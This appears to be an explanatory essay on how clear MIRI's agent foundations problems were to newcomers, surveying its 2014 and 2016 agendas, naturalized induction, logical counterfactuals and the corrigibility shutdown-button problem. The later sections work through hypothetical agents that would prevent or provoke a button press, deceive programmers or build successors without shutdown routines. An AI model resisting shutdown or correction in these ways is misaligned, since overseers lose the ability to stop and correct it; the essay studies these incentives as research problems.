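# How clear agent foundations problems were to newcomers, and how newcomers could tell whether they were making progress

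## Agent foundations and the two things a newcomer needs to know

Agent foundations is the part of AI safety research that looks for mathematical accounts of what agents are and how they should reason and decide. An agent here is anything whose actions make sense as steps towards a goal, such as a person or a chess program. The field's purpose is to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems, especially those much more capable than people, to pursue what people want from them. Arb Research, a research consultancy, described the field in its 2025 survey of technical AI safety as an attempt to formalise "building blocks" (agency, optimisation, decision theory, concepts) that might be useful to later plans for aligning a superintelligence. Most of the early work came from a small nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which gave the field its name.

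Suppose a program manages the electricity supply of an office building and runs on a computer in the basement. The textbook recipe for a good decision is to list the available actions, predict what would follow from each, and take the one with the best expected result. In symbols, the program picks the action a that maximises the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(o) is how good the outcome is. A chess program can follow this recipe in principle because it is not part of the chessboard, but the recipe is harder to apply to the electricity program, which is part of the building it has to make predictions about.

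A complete description of the building would have to include the contents of the program's own memory and everything else in the building, so it cannot fit inside that memory. The program has to work with a model that leaves things out, including parts of itself. Next, suppose the program can prove from its own code that it will not cut the power to the basement tonight. Cutting the power then has probability zero. Since P(o | a) is the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer about what would happen if the program did cut the power. The program may also be able to move to a bigger computer or rewrite its own code, in which case it has to judge whether a successor that it cannot predict in detail will manage the building properly. MIRI's researchers call anything in this position an embedded agent, meaning that it is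 part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and can be changed by it.

MIRI's researchers wanted to understand how reasoning, planning and self-modelling work before anyone relied on a system that did them better than people do. Ordinary building software gets by without such a theory because engineers watch it and fix what goes wrong. But MIRI was asking how to build AI systems far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and with such systems it may not be possible to fix things afterwards. The researchers did not intend to build an open-ended goal-pursuer straight from the theory.

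Abram Demski, one of the field's main researchers, makes a version of the argument in his mentor profile for MATS, an AI safety fellowship programme. He holds that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. Nobody can prove safety from no assumptions, but researchers can keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously. Testing alone is a weak substitute when the system is intelligent, because it can break an otherwise reliable pattern, sometimes on purpose. This is a good reason to want a theory but a weaker reason to expect one. It also leaves open whether the theory would apply to the systems that companies build, which expert reviewers doubted in 2016.

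### Two questions and a yardstick

A mathematics student who has read about the risks of advanced AI and wants to help needs to know what to work on and, once she has started, whether she is succeeding. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. She may have a clear exercise but no idea whether solving it matters, or she may be sure that a topic matters but unable to tell after six months whether she has made progress. From here on, "legibility" means how well an outsider can answer both questions from public material.

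The tests below are a yardstick made for the present purpose and do not come from the field's own literature. Four of them apply to a problem, and bear on what to work on:

- It has a precise statement, which someone who was not there when the problem came up can read and understand.
- It has an agreed success condition, so that people who argue about its importance would still agree on whether a given answer solves it.
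- There is a visible record of what others have tried, failures included.
- Someone has stated how a solution would help with the larger goal, here alignment.

The other three apply to a feedback signal, meaning anything that tells a researcher whether an attempt worked, such as a proof check, an experiment or a reviewer's verdict:

- How fast does it arrive?
- Can an outsider read it without asking an insider what it means?
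- Does it track importance as well as correctness?

Machine learning makes most of this easy. CIFAR-10, a standard teaching benchmark, consists of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. The student can download it in the morning, train a small neural network, and have a percentage score by the afternoon. She knows what the score means and can look up how other methods did, without needing to know anyone. But she won't learn from it whether sorting small pictures is worthwhile. A benchmark measures performance on a task that someone else has already judged worth measuring, and people can keep improving their scores for years after they have stopped learning much from it.

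Agent foundations research was hard to judge even for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had money, contacts and many hours of MIRI's staff time that a student would not have. In 2016 it set out to evaluate MIRI's research from five papers and results that MIRI had picked as noteworthy. Its technical advisers reviewed them, and eight academics (seven professors and a graduate student) supplied outside reviews. MIRI was not part of mainstream academia and its topics did not always fall within one academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to judge them, and one paper got only one outside reviewer for this reason. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safer AI.

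A low score on the yardstick does not make work worthless. Arb Research concedes that its survey mostly catches "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems one can already write a paper about. Some people in the field regard the pull towards such problems as a trap. AFFINE was a month-long alignment seminar for thirty participants, held near Prague in spring 2026. In the organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE* (2026), one participant recalls a compulsory session halfway through at which the organisers told everybody to stop because they were concentrating too much on legible output. The organisers complain that status and funding steer newcomers towards sub-problems that are within reach but matter less. They may be right about the incentives, but if legible output is a poor guide, newcomers still need another way to judge their progress.

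### Deconfusion, toy models and well-posed problems

Much of agent foundations does not start from a well-posed problem, meaning one stated precisely enough that people who disagree about its importance would agree on whether it had been solved. "Can White force a win from the opening position in chess?" is well-posed, because a grandmaster and a person who finds chess pointless would accept the same proof. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski describes his main line of research with the question of when one intelligence can trust another. No proof could settle that question as it stands, because neither "intelligence" nor "trust" has an agreed definition.

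Work on a question in that condition is called deconfusion. It aims first to find the right concepts and questions, and answering a question already stated comes later. Dovetail, a small research group, explains in *Deconfusion* that researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have provable properties. According to Dovetail, they have not managed to define these objects because they are still confused about how to think about the subject. Researchers also tend to believe that robust applications have to wait until they are less confused.

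One way forward is a toy model, a deliberately simplified setting in which a researcher can study one difficulty exactly. For the question about trust, the researcher starts with an agent that has to trust itself. The agent may rewrite its own code, and the researcher asks under what conditions it will keep some stated property, such as one relevant to safety. Demski calls positive answers "tiling" results. When a reader asked whether tiling meant high-fidelity copying, he replied that the agent might change nearly everything about itself so long as it kept the chosen property. He added that the hard part is trusting something at least as intelligent as yourself, because you cannot predict it in detail and so must trust it on general principles.

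Once someone writes down the agent, the property and the assumptions, the question is well-posed and a proof can answer it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions one limited result of this kind, for agents that reason under logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but has not had time to work out, such as a distant digit of pi. Demski remarks that "computational uncertainty" would have been a clearer name.

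Newcomers have the least to guide them when they turn the vague question into a toy model. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem still has much to do with trust. Deconfusion also lacks an agreed success condition, almost by definition, because anyone who could describe the right concept in advance would already have it. The difficulty remained in 2026, when the AFFINE organisers wrote that their field had so far been unable to state its core problems in satisfactory terms. They were not hostile critics, since they want more foundational work.

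### From 2013 to 2026

MIRI did not begin as a research group in this sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. The dates that matter for agent foundations come later:

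- 2013: the institute renames itself MIRI and makes technical research its main activity.
- 2014: MIRI sets out its research agenda. At its core is "highly reliable agent design", which covers world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter successors.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy reviews the work and recommends a grant of $500,000 despite strong reservations. MIRI has meanwhile added a second agenda, on machine learning.
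- 2018: Demski and his MIRI colleague Scott Garrabrant publish *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to the problems for outsiders.
- 2024: MIRI ends its agent foundations programme.

MIRI's January 2024 strategy update said that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. The public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings than expected, so policy and communications would probably come before research. MIRI's June newsletter announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. The leadership had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding,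 but decided against both. In its December end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) added that alignment research inside and outside the institute had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

Soares's December 2020 remark that a MIRI research push had "largely failed" is easy to misapply to agent foundations. He meant the separate, engineering-heavy programme that MIRI had started in 2017. The leadership's 2024 comments on agent foundations were about time. They did not say that the problems were badly posed or the theorems wrong, so a newcomer can learn rather little from the closure about how clear the problems were or how to tell whether she is making progress. The first comment under the June newsletter asked for a postmortem.

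People close to the work disagree about how it went. One MIRI employee, speaking personally in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had seen only limited progress. The two judgments cover different periods, since the reviewers read nothing later than 2016, and an employee is not a neutral judge. Even so, a student who came across both would have had no obvious way to choose between them.

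The researchers moved on separately. Demski was unemployed for a while, opened a page for donations, and kept working on the same problems; by 2026 he was a research scientist at AFFINE. Garrabrant left to work independently. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists a recent paper he wrote with Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher, and others. Eisenstat has also published a theory called condensation, about how descriptions of the world divide into concepts, and *Research Directions in Condensation* refers to 2026 posts on it by several other people. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment at MIRI, now works on enhancing human intelligence. Gretta Duleba, formerly MIRI's communications manager, writes in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI still does some technical alignment research, though as a much smaller share of its work than before.

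The field is small. The data behind the 2025 survey, on the Shallow Review website, include no headcount for agent foundations itself. They list one to ten full-time researchers for tiling, naming only Demski, and three for the learning-theoretic agenda, a neighbouring programme led by Vanessa Kosoy. The same table lists 100 to 200 people reverse-engineering neural networks. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Alex Altair estimated that his own group, Dovetail, had about two full-time researchers over that year. Researchers still meet regularly. Iliad's *Announcing* invited applications for the third Agent Foundations conference, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with room for about 35 people. Iliad also planned a broader conference on the mathematics of alignment for 150 to 200 people that August.

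Newcomers can still apply to work with Demski through MATS. Applicants must be able to read and write proofs and have some fluency with probability and expected utility. Demski rates a candidate's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, and he warns that a strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting.

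## The 2014 research agenda as a list of problems

A student who wanted to work on agent foundations at the start of 2015 could begin with *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which MIRI had just released. It surveyed six research topics in about a dozen pages and set each open problem apart from the running text, with a name, one or more questions and a pointer to further discussion. Soares and his MIRI colleague Benja Fallenstein called it a "call to arms". According to the agenda, an AI system much smarter than people would have to pursue its goals reliably, the goals would have to be good ones, and the system would have to help its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

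The student could also read companion papers. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* lists six of them, with four on highly reliable agent design and one each on value learning and corrigibility. (An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist when its operators correct it or shut it down.) An annotated bibliography summarised research in each area up to January 2015. MIRI collected the documents on a web page, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, where it said it hoped the open problems would guide researchers eager to do early work on alignment.

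That web page uses the agenda's second title. MIRI renamed the overview in July 2016, ahead of its publication in a Springer anthology, to distinguish it from a new agenda on machine learning. The revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), has the same fifteen problems as the first release but moves the reasons for choosing them from the end to near the beginning.

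### Why these problems

Soares and Fallenstein looked for topics that were tractable, uncrowded, focused, and unsafe to delegate to machines. A topic was tractable if its open problems were concrete and researchers could make progress on them immediately. It was uncrowded if few people were studying it and ordinary AI research might not solve it. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because a lively community was already working on it. Focused topics would help with building aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent ones.

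The last criterion rests on the idea that early smarter-than-human systems could do much of the remaining research. A system with poor eyesight has a reason to improve its own vision, because seeing better helps with almost any goal. But a system with a reason to deceive its programmers is a bad choice for designing ways to prevent that deception.

These criteria explain how the problems relate to alignment, which a newcomer needs to know, but they help much less with recognising an answer. Choosing uncrowded problems even makes that harder, since a subject with few researchers has few textbooks, referees or failed attempts to learn from.

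Soares and Fallenstein used "tractable" in a weak sense. In the first release, a topic only had to contain some concrete open problems to count as tractable. The revised definition applies to the problems themselves, but they add that it is "less clear whether they can be fully solved". The student therefore needed some way to recognise partial progress.

Luke Muehlhauser (2015), then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* on the Future of Life Institute's website that the work should be technical wherever possible "so that clear progress can be shown". His example was finding a formal solution to a problem that nobody could yet solve even with unlimited computing power. Such a solution only has to define a perfect answer exactly, and need not be practical.

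### The example of computer chess

Soares and Fallenstein took their model of such a solution from chess. In an 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. His reason was that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move follows necessarily from a chess position.

In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could, in principle, play perfect chess. It would build a tree with the current position at the root, a branch for every legal move, and further branches for every reply, until each line of play ends. It would then work backwards from the endings, counting a position as winning for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it knows what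 her shortcuts are approximating.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted something similar for general intelligence. They distinguished knowing exactly what problem a system should solve from knowing why a particular system will solve it. The second had to wait for real systems, but they thought researchers could start on the first.

The chess analogy explains why a solution would be valuable better than it explains how to recognise one. Chess players had agreed on the rules and on what counted as checkmate long before Shannon, so anyone could check his account against them. For an agent that is part of its world, much of the research problem is working out what corresponds to those rules.

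### Fifteen problems and three kinds of answer

Soares and Fallenstein label fourteen of the problems technical and one philosophical. Eight of the technical problems concern highly reliable agent design, three concern tolerance of human error, and three concern specifying values. The table groups all fifteen by the kind of answer they need. The grouping is a judgement, and a few problems could go in a different group. Domesticity, for instance, needs a method for making an agent have a low impact, but finding one first requires deciding what low impact means.

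| Answer needed | Problem | Question in plain words | Part of the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Naturalized induction | What is the prediction task for an agent inside the world it predicts, and how should we score it? | Reliable design |
| Definition | Theory of counterfactuals | What must "would happen if" mean for a procedure to find an agent's best action every time? | Reliable design |
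| Definition | Logical counterfactuals | If a program chose something it does not in fact choose, what would follow for other programs? | Reliable design |
| Definition | Corrigibility | What sort of reasoning suits an agent that may be incomplete and dangerously flawed? | Error tolerance |
| Definition | Domesticity | How can we safely give an agent a reason to have little impact? | Error tolerance |
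| Definition | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | What should one do when unsure what one should do? | Value specification |
| Object with stated properties | Logical priors | Which starting probabilities for logical statements are satisfactory, and can a limited reasoner approximate them? | Reliable design |
| Object with stated properties | Utility indifference | Is there a utility function that lets an agent's preferences switch on demand, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the switch? | Error tolerance |
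| Method | Ontology identification | How can we find the things a goal refers to inside a model that describes the world in other terms? | Reliable design |
| Method | Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate probabilities over complete logical theories? | Reliable design |
| Method | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about a smarter agent whose actions it cannot work out in advance? | Reliable design |
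| Method | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust another that reasons the way it does, without paradoxes of self-reference? | Reliable design |
| Method | Multi-level world-models | How can a system build models at several levels from sense data, so that we can locate its goals in them? | Value specification |
| Method | Ambiguity identification | Which differences between cases does a set of training data leave untested? | Value specification |
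| Method | Operator modelling | How can a system model its operator accurately, as part of the world, and extract the operator's preferences? | Value specification |

### Naturalized induction

This problem is modeled on one that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. Each turn, a predictor states the probability that the next bit from its environment will be a 1 rather than a 0, and then receives the bit. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, explains that three choices turn this set-up into a fully stated problem.

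The first choice is what counts as a possible environment, and Solomonoff allowed any computer program that writes out bits. Next comes the score. On an environment M, a predictor A scores

S(A, M) = Σ [ Mₜ log Aₜ + (1 − Mₜ) log(1 − Aₜ) ],

where the sum runs over turns t, Mₜ is the bit that arrives and Aₜ is the probability that A gave to a 1. Only one of the two terms counts on any turn. If the predictor says 90% and a 1 arrives, it scores log 0.9, or about −0.1. If a 0 arrives, it scores log 0.1, or about −2.3.

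The remaining choice is how much each environment counts. Solomonoff gave simple environments more weight, so the total score is the sum over all M of 2^(−length of M) × S(A, M). A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth as much weight.

As stated, the problem is well-posed, and an ideal solution is not hard to find. The solution starts with every program, giving simpler ones more weight. It crosses out each program that gets a bit wrong and predicts the next bit using the weights of those that remain. This procedure is impossible to run, but in 1978 Solomonoff proved that its predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever a computer could in principle calculate those probabilities.

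Solomonoff's predictor sits outside the environment. Rob Bensinger, in a series of posts on the subject, calls such reasoners "Cartesian", because they assume a strict boundary between themselves and the world. Naturalized induction is what remains of the problem without the boundary, and all three choices become open questions again:

- The possible environments should be ones that contain the predictor, but researchers have struggled to define what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real world, whose physics may turn out to differ from current theories.
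- The score is unclear because the predictor can now change what it predicts. A program that manages a building's electricity could forecast the third floor's use perfectly by cutting the floor off. Should that count as good prediction?
- It is not obvious how to measure simplicity across "possible realities" if they are not just computer programs.

Limiting the ideal predictor to a practical size does not help. Suppose it considers only environments that take at most t steps of computation per turn. Checking them all takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so the world that contains it also takes more than t steps and is not among the environments it considers. As Soares points out, the predictor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence.

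The student can see what form an answer should take, since she has to fill in the same three blanks that Solomonoff filled, but she has no agreed way to tell whether she has filled them in correctly. She does have test cases, such as Soares's "Heating Up game". In this game, an agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or get all ten by doing a calculation that takes a very large amount of computing. But the box contains a thermometer, and it destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot.

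Marcus Hutter's AIXI framework, which extends Solomonoff's set-up from predicting to acting, cannot describe the game. In AIXI, the environment receives only the agent's chosen actions, so it cannot react to the heat the agent produces while choosing. A newcomer can reject any new definition that fails to describe the game, but a definition that does describe it might still be wrong for some other reason.

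### Logical counterfactuals

The standard example of this problem is a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of a program. Each copy gets a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) starts with causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. Neither copy's action causes the other's, so the theory treats the probability p that the other copy cooperates as fixed. Cooperating then gives 2p on average, and defecting gives 3p + (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. Defecting is better whatever p is, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

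But identical deterministic programs cannot choose differently, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each, and cooperating gives the better one. To reach this conclusion, an agent has to work out what would happen if both its program and the copy gave a different output. This is a logical counterfactual, because a deterministic program can give only one output on the same input.

Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to make the idea precise. In the graph-based version, a diagram of the world uses one node for the algorithm that both copies run. The agent changes that node and follows the consequences. Nobody knew how to draw the diagram from a detailed physical description of the world. A procedure for doing so would have to recognise the same algorithm written in another programming language, and deal with an opponent that matches the agent only 80% of the time.

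In the second attempt, which needs no diagram, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof of a statement like "if my program returns this policy, the outcome is that one". It picks the first policy for which it finds such a proof. This can go wrong for a trivial program that always returns Low. Suppose High, Medium and Low would lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program never returns Medium. In standard logic anything follows from a false assumption, so one can also prove that if the program returns Medium, the outcome is worth 3. The method may therefore name Medium as the best policy.

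Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had shown in 2014 that the method avoids this problem when it evaluates its own choices. If it proved that it would not choose a policy, it would then choose that policy, a contradiction. But the method still needs a proof that a policy leads to a good outcome, and such proofs may not exist when the world is random or when other agents are also searching for proofs.

Newcomers to this problem can learn from past attempts, because the failures are public and explained. Soares and Fallenstein also presented their 2015 paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, at an academic conference. It is less clear what would count as solving the problem. Many decision theorists think that defecting against a copy of oneself is rational, so even the leading test case is in dispute. Soares and Fallenstein say it is not clear that their remaining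 questions "are meaningful", or that a satisfactory method exists, so a student could spend a year on the problem without knowing whether it has a solution.

The problem stayed open for years. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) offered an informal scheme and hoped someone would formalise it further. A later philosophy paper, *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, examines functional decision theory, which MIRI's researchers developed from this line of work. The theory starts from the idea that agents use decision algorithms, and one complaint in the paper is that the theory's proponents say little about what this means.

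The two problems are also hard to work on separately. An agent inside the world has to reason about things it cannot compute, so naturalized induction depends on logical uncertainty. Logical counterfactuals may depend on it too. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), nobody had a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty either.

### Objects and methods

Utility indifference comes closest to being well-posed. In the agenda's toy version, an agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, but it should have no reason to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it. A student with a candidate utility function and a model of the situation can calculate whether the agent gains by interfering. But Soares and Fallenstein call an existing technique by Stuart Armstrong a partial solution that is "not a fully satisfactory one", so they evidently wanted more than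 their one-sentence question asks for. The paper they cite for discussion had not yet come out.

The agenda asks for a "satisfactory" logical prior, which is a set of starting probabilities for logical statements that the reasoner has not yet proved or disproved. It then says it is not yet clear which properties are desirable or even possible. People still got definite results. Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive prior, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer can approximate it. The proof gave clear feedback about one candidate but did not settle what the right properties are. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* later reported success in getting two desirable properties separately but difficulty in getting both at once.

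The methods vary more. For the Löbian obstacle, the student begins with a known barrier. An agent would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. Results in logic going back to Kurt Gödel show that a formal system that reasons this way is inconsistent. The student can write down a proposed way around the barrier and check it.

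Ambiguity identification is the problem on the list most like ordinary machine learning. If the training examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, a system might conclude that people value anything human-shaped that looks happy, including simple animatronics. It ought to notice that the examples never separate real people from imitations, and ask whether the difference matters. A student could build a data set with a known gap and see whether her method finds it. But the agenda does not specify how many questions the system may ask or how many mistakes are acceptable, so she would have to decide how to score the method herself.

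### What early readers objected to

When Soares announced the agenda online, some readers doubted that there was anything for the definitions to capture. One argued that human intelligence is a collection of heuristics and ways of learning more of them, and that people manage without an algorithm for naturalized induction or explicit logical priors. On this view, searching for an ideal that the heuristics approximate was like searching for El Dorado.

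Soares agreed that evolution had produced intelligence in roughly that way and that engineers might do the same, but he expected the result to be hard to align. He also asked how the critic would build a general intelligence with unlimited computing power, reasoning that this should be easier than building one with limited power. The critic answered that AIXI already shows how. Soares replied that AIXI leaves naturalized induction, counterfactuals and logical uncertainty unresolved even with unlimited power.

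They did not reach agreement. Newcomers can still use Soares's question to quickly spot a proposal that amounts to adding parts until the machine thinks, but the question cannot persuade someone who denies that intelligent systems need answers to these problems.

Another reader thought that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype would be immensely valuable. Soares agreed that a prototype would help, but none existed, and he thought it unwise to wait for one. A third asked what "human interests" meant. Soares said that he did not have a satisfactory description, even a vague one, and that the agenda says little about the question because it was not yet very technical. Because the agenda favored tractable problems, it gave little attention to a central question of alignment.

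The exchange that best showed how clear the problems were to newcomers was about the supporting paper on logical uncertainty. A graduate student with a science background asked whether the subject was just fuzzy logic, and said that "impossible possibilities" sounded like a contradiction. One of the authors gave the example of a short program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, that is less than a googol symbols long. The program could report success or failure, and one of those results was logically impossible, but nobody knew which.

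The student said that this one reply cleared up a lot, though getting it had required access to an author. The student also suggested submitting the paper for peer review, to get feedback and add credibility. The author thought submission very unlikely because the paper was an overview without particularly new results, and said that the field had a long history and was not short of credibility.

### The 2016 machine-learning agenda

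MIRI's second agenda was easier for an outsider to enter. In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described eight research areas in terms that a machine-learning student would mostly know already:

- **Inductive ambiguity identification:** getting a system to notice when its training data do not settle how to classify a new case.
- **Robust human imitation:** training a system to imitate people doing complex tasks.
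- **Informed oversight:** training a system to act in ways that its overseer can accurately assess.
- **Generalizable environmental goals:** giving a system goals about the world, so that fooling its sensors does not count as success.
- **Conservative concepts:** training a classifier to exclude highly unusual examples.
- **Impact measures:** penalising side effects.
- **Mild optimization:** getting a system to stop once it has done well enough.
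- **Averting instrumental incentives:** removing default reasons to deceive operators or compete for resources.

Both agendas include ambiguity identification, so their treatments of it can be compared directly. The 2014 agenda covers it in a short passage with one question. Taylor and colleagues begin with a well-known parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to measure brightness. They then review existing research on the problem, including a framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows").

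A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data. It labels a new picture only if all of those hypotheses agree. If they disagree, as "tank type" and "brightness" would about an American tank in sunshine, it outputs "don't know" and a person supplies the label. Researchers can prove that, under certain conditions, the learner makes no critical errors and needs a person's help only a limited number of times. One condition is that the hypotheses include a correct one from the start. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple kinds of hypothesis.

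Unlike the 2014 question, this gives a student somewhere to start. She can try to prove a similar guarantee under weaker assumptions, or for a richer class of hypotheses such as neural networks. Specialists in learning theory could judge her result without having an opinion about superintelligence.

Familiar language helped less with other areas. The student could understand the wording of the informed oversight problem but would still have to work out what counts as solving it. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that writes stories and might plagiarise in ways that are hard to spot. One proposal is for the system to produce a report with each story, such as a list of the works it drew on. But they don't know what form the report should take in general, since the system might misbehave in a way that no one thought to ask about. They say much work remains before researchers know what sort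 of guarantee they would want.

They also required a solution to keep working for systems far more capable than any that existed, so a good test score was not enough. A solution that relies on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy is not good enough in the long term. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others on practical safety problems in modern machine learning, was more concrete than either of MIRI's agendas. They had chosen broader and less explored topics, and spent less time on areas where a newcomer could build on an existing research programme.

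## How a vague question becomes a problem with a checkable answer

The 2014 agenda described two problems, an AI with a shutdown button and a reasoner that is unsure about mathematics, but stated neither fully. Researchers later specified both in enough detail for an outsider to test an answer with pencil and paper. For the shutdown button, they listed five conditions and showed that their best proposal broke three of them. For uncertainty about mathematics, they found one condition that implies most of the others.

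### From "we want an off switch" to five conditions

It is easy to make an ordinary program stop when someone presses a button. It is harder when the program is capable enough to consider disabling the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building a helper that has no button. Staying on would help such a program achieve almost any goal, so it has a reason to do these things unless its designers remove that reason.

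Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) began *Corrigibility* by broadly describing what they wanted. A corrigible agent would let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and would not deceive them. It would repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and would build new agents only if those were corrigible too. Ideally it would somehow understand that it might be flawed, but nobody was close to expressing that in mathematics. So they studied only the shutdown button, as a toy model in which the same bad incentives appear. They did not expect anyone to fit one to a real AI.

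They also explained why two obvious answers fail. Penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button gives an agent that would gain from deception a reason to look for forms of it that the penalty's definition misses. Leaving the agent unsure about its goal doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent should maximise people's inner satisfaction, and the programmers plan to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

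The model has three steps. The agent acts, then it sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then it acts again. The programmers have two utility functions, which are rules that give each outcome a number. U_N describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions:

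1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent a reason to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

A student who has taken a course in probability can work with this list. Given a candidate for U, she can look for a situation where the agent does better by breaking one of the conditions.

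### Armstrong's compensating term

Suppose an uninterrupted run is worth 10, a shutdown is worth 1, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. An agent that leaves the button alone gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 on average. If it can give up 2 units of the run's value to cut the chance of a press to 10%, it gets 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3, so it interferes.

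Making shutdown more attractive creates the opposite problem. If a shutdown is worth 20, the agent's expected value is 15 when it leaves the button alone. If it gives up 2 units to raise the chance of a press to 90%, its expected value is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.8. An agent like this might do harm on purpose so that its programmers switch it off.

Setting the value of a shutdown at exactly 10 removes both incentives here, but only while the run is still worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery, the run becomes worth more and the agent again has a reason to protect itself. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a co-author of the paper, had a technique called utility indifference that adjusts the value as things change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse,

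U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where a₁ is the agent's first action, o is what it observes and a₂ is its last action. The compensating term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁],

where E means the average the agent expects. In the example f is 10 − 1 = 9, so a shutdown is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as an uninterrupted run. If the agent interferes with the button, the run is worth only 8, f drops to 7, and a shutdown is worth 8 too. The agent gets 10 if it leaves the button alone and 8 if it interferes, whatever the chance of a press.

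The agent still shuts down after a press, because by the time it chooses its last action, it receives the fixed amount f whatever it does, and shutting down scores higher under U_S. Until then it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and believes nobody will press the button. The proposal therefore meets the condition about obeying the button and, on a suitable reading, the one about normal work.

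### Where the compensation goes wrong

The proposal fails completely on helpers and successors. For example, an agent might be writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Adding a routine that stops the machines when someone presses the button would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1. Under U_S, a shutdown is worth 1 with the routine and −100 without it, because the machines keep going.

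If the agent adds the routine, the run is worth 9.9 and f brings a shutdown up to 9.9 as well. If the agent leaves it out, the run is worth 10 and f becomes 10 + 100 = 110, so a shutdown is worth −100 + 110 = 10. The agent therefore leaves the routine out, because it gets 10 instead of 9.9 whether or not it is shut down. The compensation makes up for any damage the agent does to its own ability to shut down, so the agent won't give up even a tiny amount of value to prevent that damage.

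The conditions about preventing and causing a press are easier to misjudge. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not accept any loss under U_N just to change the chance of a press. An example with a coin toss shows that the proposal still does not meet both conditions, though a student who stopped reading at the proof would probably conclude that it does.

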